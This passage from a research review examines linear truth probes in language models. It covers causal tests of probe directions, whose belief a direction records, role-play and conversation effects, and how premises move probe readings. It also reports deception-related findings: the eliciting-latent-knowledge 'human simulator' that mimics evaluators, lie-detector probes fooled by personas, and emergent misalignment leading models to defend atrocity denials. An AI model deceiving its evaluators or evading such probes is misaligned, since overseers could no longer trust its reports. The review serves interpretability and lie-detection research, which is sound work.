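where w is the direction, scaled to a length of 1. This sets the position to zero, and zero need not be neutral. With the difference-of-means probe worked by hand earlier, for instance, removal turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4), which that probe would classify as clearly false. To erase the information without reversing it, a researcher should set the position to the midpoint between the true and false averages instead, which gives (2, 4).

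*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a nearly clean case of information that a probe can read but the model does not use. The model solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and linear probes could read a puzzle's constraints from its activations. Removing the probes' directions changed the model's behaviour only slightly, about as much as removing random directions did. Interventions on the model's whole internal state had much larger effects, so the model did depend on something in that state. Random directions are a good control for a negative result like this one but a weak control for a positive result, because most random directions in a large space matter very little and removing almost any meaningful direction will have a larger effect.

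*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found no effect from adding a truth direction to a model's activations, but its test could have missed one. The model never answered truthfully when it faced a rival, although a probe recovered the truth perfectly from its activations. Adding the direction at four strengths produced no truthful answers in 1,000 attempts at each strength, which puts the effect below 0.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. However, the additions were at most 8.6% of an activation's typical length, and the rate of truthful answers started at zero, a limitation the paper mentions. Adding the direction could have made a truthful answer ten times as likely and still left it too rare to appear. Measuring the probability of the truthful answer would have been more sensitive than counting truthful answers.

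To show that a model doesn't use a direction for a given task, a researcher would need all of the following results:

- The probe reads new statements accurately at the layer where the intervention takes place.
- Replacing the whole activation there changes the behaviour a lot, and the behaviour has room to move either way.
- Pushing along the direction and erasing it, within the range of ordinary activations, both change the behaviour no more than random directions do.
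- After the erasure, a newly trained probe can no longer read the truth of the statement from later layers.

Suppose that in the canister test, replacing the whole activation for "the blue canister has an umbrella inside" lowers the model's chance of choosing blue from 90% to 20%, a drop of 70 points. Pushing along the direction lowers it by 2 points, random directions lower it by 1 to 3, and the 95% interval for the push excludes a drop of more than 5. The direction then accounts for at most 5/70, or about 7%, of the activation's effect on the choice. We can reasonably conclude that the model does not use the direction for this task, even though the probe can read it.

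If a new probe could still detect in later layers whether a statement is true, the conclusion would be weaker, because the model may have a second copy of that information and use it when the first is gone. The researcher would then have to erase both copies and repeat the test.

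## Whose belief a direction records

A model can use a direction that records somebody else's belief. To predict text by people who disagree, it helps to keep track of what each of them thinks. A direction built from plain facts about cities could therefore record at least four things:

- what the model itself holds true;
- what most people, or most training texts, say;
- what a character in the text believes;
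- what the current speaker would assert.

All four agree on "Paris is in France". Levinstein and Herrmann include "believed by person X" and "socially acceptable to assert" among the properties that could explain a probe's success on such facts. Some of Farquhar and colleagues' probes picked up the opinion of a character called Alice. To tell the four apart, a researcher needs statements on which they differ. The table assumes the researcher has already checked the model's own view in a neutral conversation. A dash means the column does not apply.

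| Setting | Statement | Model | Most texts | Character | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question to the assistant | "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" | false | true | – | false |
| Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker secretly swaps it for almond milk | "The pitcher contains oat milk" | false | – | true | false |
| The model plays a convinced flat-earther | "The Earth is flat" | false | false | true | true |
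| The model plays a car dealer who knows that the brakes are worn but wants a sale | "The brakes are in good order" | false | – | false | true |

Every pair of columns differs in at least one row. The car dealer is needed because a sincere flat-earther asserts exactly what they believe.

Models seem to distinguish belief from assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) examined which sentences models predict a speaker called Robin will say in various situations. The predictions mostly fitted a speaker who asserts only what she believes, rather than whatever is true or whatever her evidence supports. A model that treats Robin as such a speaker would predict her words better if it kept a record of her beliefs.

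### A reporter that answers as a human would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the best-known version of this problem, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Under one such plan, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict this footage, the system must in some sense have worked out what the thief will do.

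Christiano and colleagues want to add a "reporter", which uses the system's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* translates the system's own representation of the vault into human terms, while the *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from watching the footage. Both answer no if the footage shows a thief carrying the diamond away. If the diamond is gone but perfectly faked footage shows it in place, the direct translator still answers no, but the human simulator answers yes. When the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator because it reproduces them.

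*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that simulates its evaluators can behave just like an honest one throughout training, so both would receive the same feedback. Such training could still happen to produce an honest agent.

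A probe reads activations instead of behaviour, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But people also label the statements used to train most truth probes, so a probe could record what a human would conclude.

In an encouraging early experiment, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even then. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. So a model can give a wrong answer while the right one can still be read from its activations. However, the researchers knew all the right answers, and the vault problem is about questions whose answers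 nobody knows.

### A character's belief and the facts of the story

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories like the one about Noor to look for a character's belief and the facts separately. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains, and labelled it for whether it was true in the story and for whether Noor would believe it. The two labels match if she sees the swap and are opposite if she doesn't. With equal numbers of both versions, a probe that detected only the facts would be right about Noor's belief half the time.

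They trained probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that carry information between tokens. Probes on many heads accurately predicted whether a statement was true. On most heads, probes predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate. Some heads encoded both well enough for a single probe to sort statements into all four combinations of true or false and believed or not believed.

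Zhu and colleagues then shifted the best heads' activations along the direction for "the character believes this, but it is false" and asked the model what the character believed.

| Stories answered correctly | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | DeepSeek-7B before | DeepSeek-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character has a false belief | 33% | 66% | 47% | 74% |
| Character has a true belief | 95% | 85% | 73% | 63% |
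| Both versions of the same story | 31% | 58% | 37% | 38% |

Random directions had little effect. With the push, Mistral got both versions right far more often, so the push did more than make one answer more popular. DeepSeek got both right about as often as before, so the push may mostly have changed which answer it favoured. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work by Bortoletto and colleagues found that representations of belief become more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning.

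This is good evidence that a model can keep a character's belief separate from the facts of the story. Zhu and colleagues also interpret the direction for the facts as the model's own belief, but their experiment cannot establish this. The pitcher exists only in the story, so the direction may instead record what an all-knowing narrator would say. A researcher could separate the model's belief from the narrator's by using a story set on a flat Earth, where "The Earth is flat" is true for the narrator and false for the model.

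### When the model plays the character

The model only reads about Noor, whereas Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined models that speak as the character. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B played ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five typical figures, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they compared 120 false claims that the person would have believed with 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have believed "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Since all the claims are false, a probe that records only truth should treat both sets alike.

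Sturgeon and colleagues created the personas by giving the model instructions, putting up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, or fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, a longer procedure in which the model learns from a written description of the character's outlook and from reflections in the character's voice. For comparison, they included models trained on bad medical advice. These models showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model harmful much more broadly.

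They scaled the truth probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also challenged the model's false claims with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" and asked follow-up questions whose answers depended on those claims. These are the results for Llama.

| Training | Shift towards true | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
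| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts are only roughly comparable. The figure for Open Character Training subtracts the shift for matched false claims, while the figure for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny atrocities or praise those responsible. The misaligned models also defended false claims about neutral facts, although the probe scores for those claims barely moved, so some of the models' firmness looks like a general reluctance to back down.

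The result for ordinary role-play is clearer. The fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character 98.4% of the time, but they usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often without leaving the role. The rate at which they defended claims was 64.9% for claims that were true both in the character's time and now, and 0.5% for false claims that the character would have rejected. The persona had some effect on which falsehoods the models defended, but they mostly did not treat the character's false beliefs as facts.

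Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the two kinds of false claim, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003), but perpendicular directions can still sort statements in the same way, as Ying and colleagues showed. The truth probe's scores are better evidence that these two directions sort claims differently. On average, the truth probe gave +0.41 to claims that were true then and now, −1.10 to falsehoods believed at the time, and −0.97 to falsehoods rejected at the time, so it hardly distinguished the two kinds of falsehood.

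However, that other probe may not have recorded what the persona believed. Many of the believed falsehoods were outdated theories, while the rejected ones included invented historical events, and the probe could have learned this difference instead. A researcher could test for this by presenting "The Sun goes round the Earth" to a model playing a medieval astronomer and to one playing Darwin. The sentence should fall on opposite sides for the two personas if the direction records the speaker's belief, and on the same side if it records whether a theory is outdated.

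Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that whether a probe still works when a model plays a role depends heavily on the probe's training data. They define a model's "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They collected 8,916 answers from three models speaking as the assistant and as 15 personas with false views, such as a flat-earther. They placed the true and false answers under the same persona instructions so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the instructions. In Llama-3.3-70B, this lowered one earlier probe's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranked the persona's falsehoods above the truth. Another probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

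Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on questions where the instructions required the wrong answer, and it scored 0.976. It also made no ranking errors when the instructions gave the persona a false private belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. A direction can therefore match the assistant's view while the model speaks as somebody else. But the same results would fit a direction that records the facts, because the researchers discarded every question that the assistant got wrong.

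### Statements that change sides during a conversation

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a persona in advance. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined roles that develop during a conversation. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. Their measure, the factuality margin, is the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over all the questions. A question adds 3 to the margin if the correct answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, and subtracts 3 if those scores are swapped.

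The first direction failed a simple test. When the model was told that it was "opposite day" and shown a few reversed answers, wrong answers scored higher than correct ones. The direction had probably recorded which answer was appropriate to give. Opposite-day examples were then added to the training data, so that the direction had to identify correct answers even when the instructions reversed the model's behaviour.

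This sturdier direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for questions about each topic went from positive to negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The chakra conversation is the clearer case because Lampinen and colleagues count "No" as the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?", which some philosophers would dispute.

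Both conversations were existing scripts that the researchers replayed as though Gemma had written them. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect. The readings changed much less when the replayed script showed the model answering a user's request with a science fiction story. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was taking.

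### A new belief, a role or a faulty probe

These reversals have three possible interpretations. The model may have changed its belief, it may have taken on a role, or the probe may have stopped measuring what it measured at the start.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that the direction records the belief of the role the model is playing, and the argument between the two copies is their best evidence. Someone who was persuaded would not normally change their mind each time it was their turn to speak. The weak effect of stories also fits this view, because a novelist need not adopt the views in a novel. The stable readings for general facts are less informative, since a person who came to believe in chakras would still know that sound can't travel through a vacuum.

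Those stable readings show that the probe had not failed altogether, but it could still have failed on one topic. Two results make this a serious possibility. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction just before the answer, and pushing along it made the model say "yes" more often in an empty conversation but "no" more often after the chakra conversation. In *Not One Belief*, the probe trained on the first turn gave higher readings to Qwen2.5-7B's second answers both when the model corrected a mistake and when it repeated one. If the probe tracked truth, its readings should not have risen for the repeated mistakes. This result did not hold up on new questions in four of the other models.

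A researcher could check for a faulty probe by training a new one late in the conversation, on facts unrelated to the disputed topic, and seeing whether it agrees with the old one. Sturgeon and colleagues made a similar comparison after fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment had changed Llama's truth direction considerably (its cosine similarity with the original was 0.58). But denials of atrocities had moved towards true on both probes, by 0.29 on the new one and 0.48 on the old one, so a faulty probe is unlikely to explain that shift.

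If the probe is sound, the next step is to end the role without giving the model any evidence about the claim. The readings should then revert if they reflected only a role, but persist if they reflected a belief. Lampinen and colleagues came close to this test by adding an exchange in which the user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier answers about chakras. The readings moved back substantially, but the margin stayed below zero. Because the criticism also gave reasons to doubt the claims, the shift could reflect either a weakened belief or a fading role. Telling the model only that the role-play was over would have been a cleaner test.

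A practical task can also help distinguish role-play from a change of belief. Suppose a model that has been playing a flat-earther has to write code that estimates how much fuel an airline needs to fly from Sydney to Santiago. If it calculates the distance on a globe, it has kept its old belief and only its output has changed. If it uses a flat map, and still does so after the role ends, a change of belief is the better explanation.

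On present evidence, role-play explains most of what Lampinen and colleagues found, and emergent misalignment is the strongest candidate for a real change of belief. It is still unclear why role-play barely changed the truth probe's output in Sturgeon and colleagues' study but reversed it in Lampinen and colleagues'. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each claim in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own "Yes" or "No", which may be closer to what the speaker would assert. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the claims into the model's turn, so position alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Applying both probes to the same model and conversation would show whether the probe or the conversation matters more.

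### If there is no single believer

All three interpretations assume that the model had a belief of its own. But a model might have no beliefs apart from the roles it plays, unlike an actor who plays a flat-earther and has his own views offstage. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the persona selection model, a hypothesis that a language model continually picks the persona that best fits the context, because it learned from text by many writers. The helpful assistant would then be one persona among others, though developers have trained the model to adopt it by default.

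The probe whose output still matched the assistant's view during role-play doesn't rule out this hypothesis. A model needs accurate information about the world to play many personas, including liars, who have to know what to avoid saying. It could use the same record of the facts for all of them without that record being any one persona's belief.

If there is no single believer, "What does the model really believe?" may have no answer. Researchers can still test claims that name a believer and a context. For example, someone might claim that a direction in Llama-3.3-70B records what the default assistant holds true, even while the model plays somebody else. This claim makes three predictions:

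- "The Earth is flat" stays on the false side when the model plays a flat-earther.
- A false statement that the assistant consistently accepts is on the true side.
- If developers train the assistant to accept a new falsehood, and it acts on that falsehood, the statement moves to the true side.

If the first prediction fails, the direction probably records the speaker's view. If only the first holds, it probably records the facts or what most texts say. Researchers should also state whether their claim covers one conversation or all of them, since Smolin and Wilder found that the same model can reach different views of the same case in separate runs.

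## Belief in a statement alone and belief given a premise

A statement's position along a truth direction can depend on the sentence before it, as well as on the role the model is playing. Whether that counts against the direction depends on whether the direction records unconditional or conditional belief. Unconditional belief, written P(h), is how strongly someone believes a hypothesis h without being given a premise. Conditional belief, P(h | q), is how strongly they believe h given a premise q. For example, an islander might be 78% sure that the ferry will sail today, and 90% sure that it will sail given that the storm has passed. Both figures are reasonable because the islander isn't certain that the storm has passed.

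In a prompt, a premise is just another sentence, and a reader can treat it in different ways. They can suppose that the storm has passed and work out what would follow, while keeping their own opinion about the weather. They can accept that it has passed because someone said so. Or they can disregard what was said and weigh the premise by their own view of it. If t is the probability that the reader gives to q while judging h, their degree of belief in h is

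t × P(h | q) + (1 − t) × P(h | not q)

Suppose the islander is 80% sure that the storm has passed and gives the ferry a 30% chance if the storm hasn't passed. The table shows what they should believe after someone tells them that q is correct or incorrect.

| What the islander does with q | Belief in h after "q is correct" | Belief in h after "q is incorrect" | Belief in q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
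| Supposes what they are told | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Accepts what they are told | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1 or 0 |
| Weighs q by their own view | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Supposing and accepting differ only in the last column, so we can't tell them apart by measuring belief in h straight after the premise. Weighing the premise leaves the islander's belief at its starting value of 0.78. Weighing a premise can change their belief about the ferry only if it reminds them of something they hadn't taken into account. Partial trust in the speaker gives results between the last two rows.

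A researcher could check for acceptance by changing how the premise enters the text. *Assertion and Belief* compares how models judge a sentence when a speaker asserts it and when she only reads it aloud. A model that accepts premises because somebody asserts them should respond more to the assertion than to the reading.

### Five versions of each text

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), which used the name "belief directions" in its first version, is the main study of premises and truth directions. It distinguishes "prior" belief, which is P(h), from "conditional" belief, which takes the premise as true, and "marginal" belief, which weights the premise by the probability the model assigns to it. Conditional belief here covers both supposing the premise and accepting it.

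Schouten and colleagues took their texts from two existing datasets. EntailmentBank consists of school science questions, with premises that support the right answer. One question asks why fog reduces visibility and offers two answers, that water vapour absorbs light or that water droplets scatter it. The hypothesis is that the second answer is correct. Substituting the wrong answer gives a hypothesis that the premises contradict. Each item comes in five versions, which differ only in what comes between the question and the hypothesis. The fog item has two premises, and the table shows one of them.

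| Version | Text before the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Affirmed (q⁺) | The statement "Fog is made of water droplets." is correct. |
| Negated (q⁻) | The statement "Fog is made of water droplets." is incorrect. |
| Scrambled (q̃) | The statement "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk." is correct. |
| Unrelated (q′) | The statement "Difficulty seeing means visibility decreases." is correct. |
| Absent | Nothing |

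The other dataset, SNLI, contains descriptions of pictures that the model is never shown. In one item, the premise is that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes picture A, and the hypothesis is that "The children are wet" is correct. The unrelated premise describes a different picture, B. A model should already have beliefs about fog, but its only information about the pictures comes from the text.

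The researchers negated sentences by calling them "incorrect" because adding "not" would have negated only part of their content. For example, "Four children are not playing in some water" still implies that there are four children.

They recorded the activation at the full stop after "correct" or "incorrect" in the hypothesis, at every layer, and trained linear probes on it. For each hypothesis, they combined the reading for the "correct" wording, p(h⁺), with the reading for the "incorrect" one, p(h⁻):

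p(h) = ½ × (1 − p(h⁻) + p(h⁺))

Readings of 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.75. If a premise raised both readings by 0.1, the result would still be 0.75, so a premise that only makes everything look truer does not affect this measure.

Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on texts without premises and others on texts with affirmed premises, then applied both kinds to all five versions. They used difference-of-means probes, logistic regression and two methods that need no labels: Contrast-Consistent Search, which did not reliably find a good solution with these data, and their own variant, which looks for a direction along which the activations of a statement and its negation are mirror images. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo with 7 billion, with and without instruction tuning.

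### The premise effect and four error scores

The premise effect is the change in the reading when an affirmed premise comes before the hypothesis:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

For a probe of belief given a premise, the premise effect should be positive if the premise entails the hypothesis and negative if the premise contradicts it. A probe for P(h) alone should have a premise effect of zero. The other scores express errors as multiples of the premise effect, so researchers can compare probes that respond strongly to premises with probes that respond weakly.

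- E1 = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE|, the effect of a scrambled premise
- E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|, the effect of an unrelated premise
- E3 = max((p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0), the sign-violation score
- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|, the effect of changing "correct" to "incorrect"

E1 and E2 should be zero, since neither gibberish nor an irrelevant fact bears on the hypothesis. If a real premise raises the reading from 0.50 to 0.75 and a scrambled one raises it to 0.70, E1 is 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8.

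E3 and E4 measure departures from opposite ideals. If a model accepts premises as stated, affirming and denying a supporting premise should shift its belief in the hypothesis in opposite directions, or the denial should at least give the hypothesis no support. E3 is above zero when both shift that belief in the same direction. If a model instead relies on its own belief about the premise, whether the text calls the premise correct or incorrect should have no effect. E4 is above zero when it does have an effect.

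E3 and E4 both depend only on the ratio r = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, which compares the effect of denying the premise with the effect of affirming it. E3 is r when r is positive and 0 otherwise, and E4 is |1 − r|.

| Effect of the denial | r | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite to the affirmation, half as large | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Same direction, half as large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
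| Identical to the affirmation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same direction, larger | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

E3 is zero only if r is zero or negative, and E4 is zero only if r is exactly 1. For a single item, their sum is always at least 1. A sum well above 1 can indicate a problem, because neither ideal allows a denial to support a hypothesis more than an affirmation does. But the sum also exceeds 1 when a denial counts against the hypothesis, which is sensible for a model that treats premises as true.

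E3 can also treat correct reasoning as an error when an item has several premises, because the negated version denies all of them at once. For example, a staircase light might have a switch at each end and be on when both switches are up or both are down. The premises that each switch is up entail that the light is on, and so do their denials. A model that reasoned correctly would have an E3 of 1. Such cases are probably rare in school science questions.

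### One probe's scores, worked through

One of the probes used logistic regression on texts without premises, at layer 16 of the smaller Llama 2 model. On EntailmentBank, its mean reading was 0.50 for hypotheses on their own. For entailed hypotheses, it was 0.78 after affirmed premises and 0.59 after negated ones. These means give

- PE = 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28
- E3 = (0.59 − 0.50) / 0.28 ≈ 0.32
- E4 = |0.59 − 0.78| / 0.28 ≈ 0.68

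The published scores are 0.21 for E3 and 1.36 for E4. They differ from scores calculated from the averages because Schouten and colleagues calculated the errors for each item before averaging, and dropped the most extreme values. Averaging the ratios for each item can give a very different result from dividing one average by another. The two invented items below have the same means as the real data.

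| | p(h) | Affirmed | Negated | PE | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Item 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.92 |

Item 2 hardly moves, but it has the larger E4 because E4 divides by the premise effect, which is only 0.08 for this item. E3 is never negative, so a denial that counts against one hypothesis can't cancel out a denial that supports another.

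The baseline probably explains much of the remaining gap. The published results give only one mean for p(h), which appears to cover both entailed and contradicted hypotheses. EntailmentBank's entailed hypotheses are right answers to school science questions, so a good probe should score them above 0.50 even without a premise. If their own mean were 0.64, the premise effect would be 0.14, half the 0.28 that the published means suggest, and the means would give an E4 of 0.19 / 0.14, or 1.36.

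### When gibberish counts as much as evidence

The next table gives results for the smaller Llama 2 model on EntailmentBank, using the most accurate layer for each probe. The affirmed and negated columns show mean readings for entailed hypotheses. The baseline takes its readings from the model's output layer instead of a probe.

| Method | Accuracy | Affirmed | Negated | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
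| Output baseline | 80% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 93% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Difference of means, trained without premises | 89% | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 96% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Difference of means, trained with premises | 89% | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |

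Premises moved the readings in the right direction on average, even for probes trained without premises. But for those probes, scrambled and unrelated premises often moved the readings about as much as real ones did. Probes on the larger Llama 2 model were no more reliable. The logistic regression probe trained without premises on that model had an E1 of 1.80, meaning that scrambled premises moved its readings nearly twice as far as real ones did.

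E1 and E2 use absolute changes, so gibberish could have scored 1 by raising some readings and lowering others at random, without making hypotheses look true. Real premises raised the average reading for entailed hypotheses and lowered it for contradicted ones, which random movement could not do. The high scores for gibberish are better evidence that the measurement is noisy than that the model believes nonsense.

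Training with premises cut E1 and E2 to between a half and two thirds of their earlier values, but some of that improvement may come from the larger premise effect in the denominator. A larger denominator lowers the score even if scrambled text moves a reading exactly as far as before.

E2 is harder to interpret on EntailmentBank because the "unrelated" premises can be relevant. They are facts that the dataset's creators ranked as potentially relevant but left out of the explanation. For the fog question, they include the fact that clouds and dust block visible light, which might reasonably affect someone's answer. In SNLI, the unrelated premise describes a different picture, so it gives no information about the one in question. The smaller model's logistic regression probe, trained without premises, still had an E2 of 1.11 on SNLI, so loosely chosen premises are not the only cause of the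 problem.

An unrelated premise could also have a reasonable effect if the direction tracks what kind of text the model is processing, as in the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues. A correctly labelled fact about clouds should then raise the model's probability that the next label is correct. That is sensible for predicting text, even though the fact is not evidence about the hypothesis itself. If this explanation is right, a high E2 would count against calling the direction a belief direction, but it would not count against the model's reasoning.

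### Two datasets, two apparent kinds of belief

These scores are for the larger Llama 2 model, using logistic regression probes trained with premises. Taken at face value, they show that the model has one kind of belief about science and another about pictures.

| Dataset | p(h) | Entailed, affirmed | Entailed, negated | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
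| SNLI | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Denying the premises in EntailmentBank removed most of the support they gave the hypothesis, as it should if the model accepts what the text says about them. Denying the premises in SNLI, which are picture descriptions, made hardly any difference. Given how the scores are defined, the model should be weighing these descriptions by how much it believes them itself.

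But the model can't see the pictures, so it has no information of its own that could justify so much confidence. If it had weighed the description of picture A using the information it had, the reading should have stayed near 0.51, but it rose to 0.88 after the text called the description incorrect. A low E4 therefore doesn't establish marginal belief. The probe or the model may be ignoring the word "incorrect" and responding to the overlap between children in water and wet children.

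A denied description can still be partly right. If five children are playing in water, a description of four is incorrect, but the children are still wet. A reader might therefore sensibly take the denied description as a hint about the picture. That could justify some rise in the reading, but hardly one almost as large as after an affirmation.

Schouten and colleagues point out another flaw in SNLI. People wrote the hypotheses in ways that often reveal the label, so a classifier can do better than chance without the premise. One of their label-free probes was 63% accurate on SNLI but showed no sensitivity to premises. A probe could also learn these wording patterns and appear to have found a model's belief about a picture the model has never seen.

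Sturgeon and colleagues cite the study in raising a related concern, that a truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A direction that tracked how well a hypothesis fits the preceding text would respond to relevant premises, but would respond to denials only to the extent that they changed that fit. The SNLI results are roughly what we would expect from such a direction.

### No layer ignored the premise

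A model might store its unconditional belief in one layer, with the premise having its effect in a later one. Schouten and colleagues looked for such a layer and did not find one. Wherever a probe did better than guessing, its readings also changed with the premises. Probes trained without premises did not isolate unconditional belief either, since they also responded to premises, though less strongly.

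They had reasoned in advance that this would be evidence against separate, perpendicular directions for belief with and without context. The conclusion holds for the directions they found, but it doesn't rule out a record of unconditional belief that a linear probe at the end of the hypothesis can't detect, such as one at an earlier token.

How damaging this is for belief directions depends on whether the model accepted the premise or only supposed it. When the islander accepts that the storm has passed, 0.90 becomes their new unconditional belief about the ferry, and they don't need to remember the old 0.78. The prompts in this study stated that each premise was correct, which encourages the model to accept it. But someone who only supposes that the storm has passed still has their original belief and should be able to return to it. If a model only supposed the premise and kept no trace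 of its original belief anywhere, that would be a serious objection.

The EntailmentBank premises are also true, and many are elementary. If a model has already learned that fog is made of water droplets, a premise stating this should give it no new information. The premise effect on this dataset may therefore come mainly from prompting the model to use relevant facts it has already learned, or from indicating which answer the text is leading up to.

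In the later layers of OLMo, instruction tuning shifted errors from E3 towards E4, so it mattered more whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when it would otherwise represent them as false. That would make sense for a model trained to follow instructions. But the tuned model might just be better at understanding the word "incorrect", and the comparison covers only two models, each with 7 billion parameters.

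### Moving a premise along the direction

Changing the text of a premise changes much more than how true it looks, so in a second experiment Schouten and colleagues left the text alone and pushed the premise's activations along the truth direction. They did this in layers 8 to 14 of the larger Llama 2 model, at the word "correct" or "incorrect" and the full stop after it. Each push was as long as the distance between the average activations of true and false statements. They then measured the hypothesis's activations along the same direction.

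Pushing affirmed premises towards false lowered the readings of hypotheses they entailed and raised those of hypotheses they contradicted. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. Directions from logistic regression had less effect than those from the difference of means or the mirror-image method. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that equally accurate probes can have very different effects when used this way.

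Entailed and contradicted hypotheses moved in opposite directions. If attention had simply copied the push from the premise to the hypothesis, the probe would have detected every hypothesis moving the same way. The model must therefore have combined the altered premise with some information about how the two sentences are related. This result is the study's best evidence that a truth direction takes part in reasoning.

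The push had at most about a third of the effect of rewriting the premise. With the difference-of-means probe, the mean reading for entailed hypotheses in this model was 0.86 after affirmed premises and 0.58 after negated ones, a gap of 28 points. The model may represent the rest of the difference in other directions or at other tokens, including the words of the premise, which the push left unchanged.

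The experiment measured only the probe's reading of the hypothesis, so it doesn't show whether the push would have changed the model's answer. Ravfogel and colleagues provide some evidence on this question from a newer model, Llama-3-8B. When false sentences came before a statement, intervening on the model's truth encoding tended to raise the probability of the correct ending.

### Evidence from newer models

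The study used Llama 2, released in July 2023, and OLMo, released in early 2024, and its largest model had 13 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have measured the four scores on newer or larger models, though several later studies are relevant to parts of the result.

Llama-2-7B may have been an unusually poor model to study. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but worked on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. If Llama-2-7B had no consistent truth direction even for single sentences, it probably had none that handled denied premises well.

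In Llama-3.1-8B, the same study found that probes trained on single statements also worked on questions about a passage and on summaries of news articles. Their accuracy on exam questions was nearly the same whether the five worked examples in the prompt were all correct or the last three were wrong. Those examples are a kind of irrelevant context, so this result is more encouraging than the high E2 scores. However, accuracy here measures how well the probe ranks right answers above wrong ones, so individual readings could still have changed a lot as long as the right answers scored higher.

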